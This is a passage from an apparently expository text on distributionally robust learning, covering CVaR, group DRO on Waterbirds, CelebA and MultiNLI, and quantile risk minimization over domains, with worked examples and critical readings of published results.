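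The formula is the same ramp that appeared for perturbations, but it caused no such collapse there because the order of operations was different. With perturbations, the ramp applies to the share of failures at each input, and the results are then averaged over inputs. If each loss of 4 in the table above counts as an error, both models are wrong on 25% of the pairs, but the averaged ramp at $\rho=0.25$ is 1 for the even model and 0.25 for the uneven one. A tail over examples uses a single ramp, with no averaging afterwards.

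In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) had already proved a more general version. They limit the reweighting by an $f$-divergence, a family of distances between distributions that includes relative entropy. When every loss is 0 or 1, an opponent can only distinguish examples with loss 0 from those with loss 1, so again the result depends only on the error rate.

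The collapse is less complete for cross-entropy, which networks train on instead of the 0-1 loss. Hu and colleagues show that if every possible classifier is available and the data distribution is known, some solution of the robust problem makes the same predictions as the Bayes-optimal classifier for the *training* distribution. For a limited class of classifiers with a single real-valued output, they show that any stationary point of the reweighted training problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss can lead to a different classifier, but it is also more sensitive to outliers such as mislabelled examples, which tend to have a high loss and so a high weight.

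### Letting a random model answer

Zhai and colleagues avoid the collapse by picking a model at random for each prediction. They illustrate this with five classifiers, each 90% accurate, no two of which are wrong on the same example. Each classifier alone has a CVaR of 1 at $\rho=0.1$, because its errors make up the entire worst 10% of examples. Picking one of the five at random for each prediction gives half of the examples an expected loss of 0.2 and the other half a loss of 0. Average accuracy stays at 90%, but CVaR falls to 0.2. They prove that a randomized model never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error.

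To build such an ensemble, they use a form of boosting:

1. Find the capped weights on which even the best of the existing models does badly.
2. Train a new model on the reweighted examples.
3. After a set number of rounds, choose the probabilities of the models to minimize the CVaR of the mixture, which is a linear program.

On four benchmark datasets, this gave better tail performance than training a deterministic model. The five-model example is less convincing than it looks, because a majority vote of the same models would make no errors. The benefit also depends on drawing a new model for each prediction. If a company draws one model and uses it for everybody, the same 10% of people always get the wrong answer, as with a deterministic model.

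### Reweighting whole groups

Hu and colleagues take away the opponent's freedom instead. The user sorts the training data into groups, for example by class or by the place of collection, and every example in a group gets the same weight. The opponent can then no longer pick out the errors one by one. For one choice of divergence and a small enough limit $d$, the worst reweighted risk is

$$R + \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\sum_g p_g\,(R_g-R)^2}$$

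where $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ and $R$ is the overall risk. If two equally large groups have error rates of 5% and 25%, the average is 15% and the standard deviation 10 points. At $d=0.5$ the worst reweighted error is about 22%, which corresponds to a population with 85% of its members in the second group.

They tested this with linear models, using relative entropy and again a limit of 0.5. Each cell gives the ordinary test error, followed by the test error under the worst reweighting of the classes:

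| Dataset | Ordinary training | Free reweighting of examples | Reweighting of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3% / 30.4% | 15.4% / 30.4% | 18.7% / 19.1% |
| Letter | 14.3% / 36.6% | 15.2% / 34.7% | 19.3% / 22.5% |
| Satimage | 25.2% / 39.5% | 30.8% / 47.9% | 32.2% / 39.6% |

Free reweighting barely helped on Adult and hurt on Satimage. Reweighting the classes nearly closed the gap on Adult but raised ordinary error by 3.4 points. On Satimage, it raised ordinary error by seven points with no benefit.

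### Group DRO and its update

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimize the largest average loss of any group, $\max_g R_g(h)$. This protects against every mixture of the groups, because the expected loss is linear in the mixing weights and so is highest when one group has all the weight. Because the loss is still averaged within each group, the group DRO objective also lies between the mean loss over all examples and the maximum.

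Their groups combine the label with a feature that predicts it in most, but not all, of the training data. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are much more common in the contradictions.

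The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group and alternates between the weights and the network:

1. Draw a group $g$ and an example from it, and compute the loss.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q\ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, multiplied by the new $q_g$.

Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, the step size is 0.5, and an example from the second group has a loss of 2. The second group's weight is multiplied by $e$, about 2.72, and after rescaling the weights are 27% and 73%. Groups with persistently high losses gain weight until the network improves on them. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which switched to whichever group was worst, was unstable in some settings. Their version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

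### Networks that fit every training example

A large network can classify all its training examples correctly with almost no loss. The training loss is then near zero for every group and every reweighting of the examples, so a robust objective has almost nothing left to improve in either the average or the worst case. The failures appear only on test data, where the small groups have a much larger generalization gap.

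Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the networks from fitting everything, either with a penalty on the size of the weights, up to 10,000 times as strong as usual, or by ending training early. Each cell gives the average test accuracy, followed by the accuracy on the worst group:

| Dataset and setting | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual settings | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
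| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| CelebA, usual settings | 94.8% / 41.1% | 94.7% / 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% / 37.8% | 93.5% / 86.7% |
| MultiNLI, usual settings | 82.5% / 65.7% | 82.0% / 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% / 66.0% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, the strong penalty alone lowered accuracy on the worst group. When a network can't fit every example, minimizing the average loss makes it fit the rare group poorly. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training classified only 35.7% of that group's *training* images correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

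Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO brought no improvement at the usual settings. Their results match this claim on CelebA and nearly match it on MultiNLI, but their table shows a gain of 17 points on Waterbirds.

Even with the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. One way to correct for this is to add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples. At $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.04 for a group of 3,000, so training has to push the small group's loss lower. With this correction, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. At $C=4$ the correction was too large, and the model did worse on the larger groups.

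Much of the benefit doesn't require DRO at all. Sagawa and colleagues also tried sampling every group equally often, with the regularization tuned for each method:

| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling achieved nearly nine tenths of the gain on the two image datasets but did worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI. Fixed weights can fail because groups differ in difficulty as well as size. For non-convex losses, there may also be no fixed weights that select the model with the lowest maximum group loss, just as no weighted sum of clean and adversarial loss could select the compromise model B in the earlier example.

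Under group DRO, the larger groups lose some accuracy. The remaining failures can still fall entirely on people whose group nobody listed, or on a minority inside a listed group, since group DRO uses only each group's average loss.

### Group methods in 2025 and 2026

These accuracies date from 2019, but the objective is still in use. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies it to patients who have had different combinations of clinical tests, because the mix in the training data depends on which tests doctors happened to order. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) combines it with privacy-preserving training.

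Recent evaluations are less favourable than the original experiments. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods on image tasks with little data and a very strong misleading feature. Methods that first use explanations of the network's decisions to locate the misleading feature generally did better than group DRO. The most consistent one alters images so that the network's answer changes, has a teacher label them, and adds to the training set those whose true class hasn't changed. The comparison doesn't directly test the 2019 recipe, because Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to an already biased network instead of training with it from the start. They also cite several benchmark studies with mixed results. In some of these, ordinary training matched or beat the specialized methods.

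Their practical objections are harder to answer. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and such labels are rarely available. Labelling examples by hand is often infeasible, and the automatic tool they tested struggled with complex features and very small groups. Tuning is also unreliable if the validation data contain only a handful of examples from the rare group. With five such examples, a model with 80% accuracy on that group has about a one-in-three chance of a perfect score.

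Another weakness is that the guarantee covers new mixtures of the same groups but not changes within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped notably. On the original CelebA data, a method called PDE had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method, but PDE's accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the minority group changed. High worst-group accuracy on the standard test sets is therefore weak evidence that a model will perform well on a minority group whose make-up differs from the training sample.

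### Quantile risk over domains

The system will meet domains that are absent from the training data, so minimizing the maximum risk over the known ones isn't enough. Minimizing it over all conceivable domains is hopeless without assumptions about how they can differ. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, assume that training and test domains are independent draws from one distribution over domains. They then minimize the level that the risk stays below with a chosen probability $1-\rho$. This is the quantile loss with domains in place of perturbations, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* has a chapter on each. For perturbations under the 0-1 loss, success means a correct answer, but for domains it only means a risk below a level determined by training, so a model can "generalize with 90% probability"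 at a risk that is too high to be useful.

The algorithm computes the model's risk on each training domain, replaces each risk with a small bell curve, and minimizes the quantile of the smooth distribution these curves form. Suppose the risks on five domains are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. With one of the two standard rules that Eastwood and colleagues use for the width of the curves, the 90% quantile is 0.64 and the 99% quantile is 0.81. Both are above the highest observed risk, so the estimate allows for domains worse than any in the training data, but how much worse depends on the width rule.

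The widths grow with the spread of the risks, so a strict tolerance penalizes differences between domains. This can help on a coloured version of MNIST, where colour predicts the class with 10% errors in one training domain and 20% in the other, while the digit's shape gives 25% errors in both. Colour is better both on average and in the worst training domain, but the colours are reversed in the test domain, where relying on them gives 90% errors. If we estimate the quantile by fitting a single bell curve to the two error rates, colour has a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Its estimated quantile passes 25% once $1-\rho$ exceeds about 92%, and shape then has the lower estimated quantile.

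In the experiment, accuracy on the test domain was 27.9% with ordinary training, 29.0% with group DRO and 71.4% with quantile training. Group DRO and quantile training both started from an ordinarily trained network. A model trained on digits without colour reached 72.1%. The result supports using the tolerance to favour stable features, but not interpreting it as a probability, because there were only two training domains and the test domain was nothing like a random draw from the same source.

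### How few domains limit the estimate

A tolerance of 10% concerns the worst tenth of domains, and a small sample may contain none of them. With five training domains, the probability of missing them all is $0.9^5$, or 59%. DomainBed, a common collection of benchmarks, has datasets with four or six domains each, and Eastwood and colleagues accept that these are too few to compare tail performance. They report average accuracy instead, which is 64.1% for quantile training, 63.3% for ordinary training and 64.6% for the best method in the comparison.

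The precision of the estimated probability depends on the number of domains sampled. For a single model chosen in advance, the observed distribution of risks over $m$ domains is everywhere within $\sqrt{\ln 40/(2m)}$ of the true one, with 95% confidence. This margin is 61 percentage points for five domains and 14 for 100, and reducing it to five points takes 738 domains. More examples from the same domains don't reduce it, since they only make the estimate of each domain's risk more precise. The generalization bound of Eastwood and colleagues likewise has one error term that shrinks with the number of examples per domain and another that shrinks only with the number of domains.

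Their best test used iWildCam, where the task is to identify animals in pictures from automatic cameras and each camera is a domain. There were 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing. These are the risks over the test cameras:

| Training | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, $\rho=0.5$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
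| Quantile, $\rho=0.1$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, $\rho=0.01$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Quantile training clearly reduced the high risks. However, the results match the tolerances less closely than Eastwood and colleagues suggest. Of the five tolerances they tried, 10% and 1% gave the lowest risk at the corresponding quantiles, but training for the median gave a higher median risk than training for the 90% quantile. The mean risk also fell, although it isn't what the objective minimizes. They suggest that the sample of 48 cameras may be unrepresentative, or that the test cameras are harder than the training ones.

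On a second dataset of molecules with 44,930 training domains, a 1% tolerance cut the highest test risk from 16.04 under ordinary training to 7.16 and left the mean almost unchanged (0.053 against 0.051). The published group DRO rows for this dataset exactly repeat all seven iWildCam quantiles, evidently by mistake, so only the comparison with ordinary training is usable.

For a real application, Eastwood and colleagues propose choosing 100 American hospitals at random, training a model on their data with the chosen tolerance, and deploying it in all American hospitals. They concede that this would be expensive, that hospitals aren't independent because they share funders and suppliers, and that new hospitals might differ from those in the sample.

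At a 10% tolerance, the model may exceed its target risk at one hospital in ten, and every patient there is exposed to the higher risk. A second scan often corrects an error caused by random noise, but it may not help when the cause is the hospital's equipment or patient population. The quantile also ignores how far the risk exceeds the target at those hospitals. CVaR over domains would account for the size of their losses, but it is even harder to estimate from a few domains.
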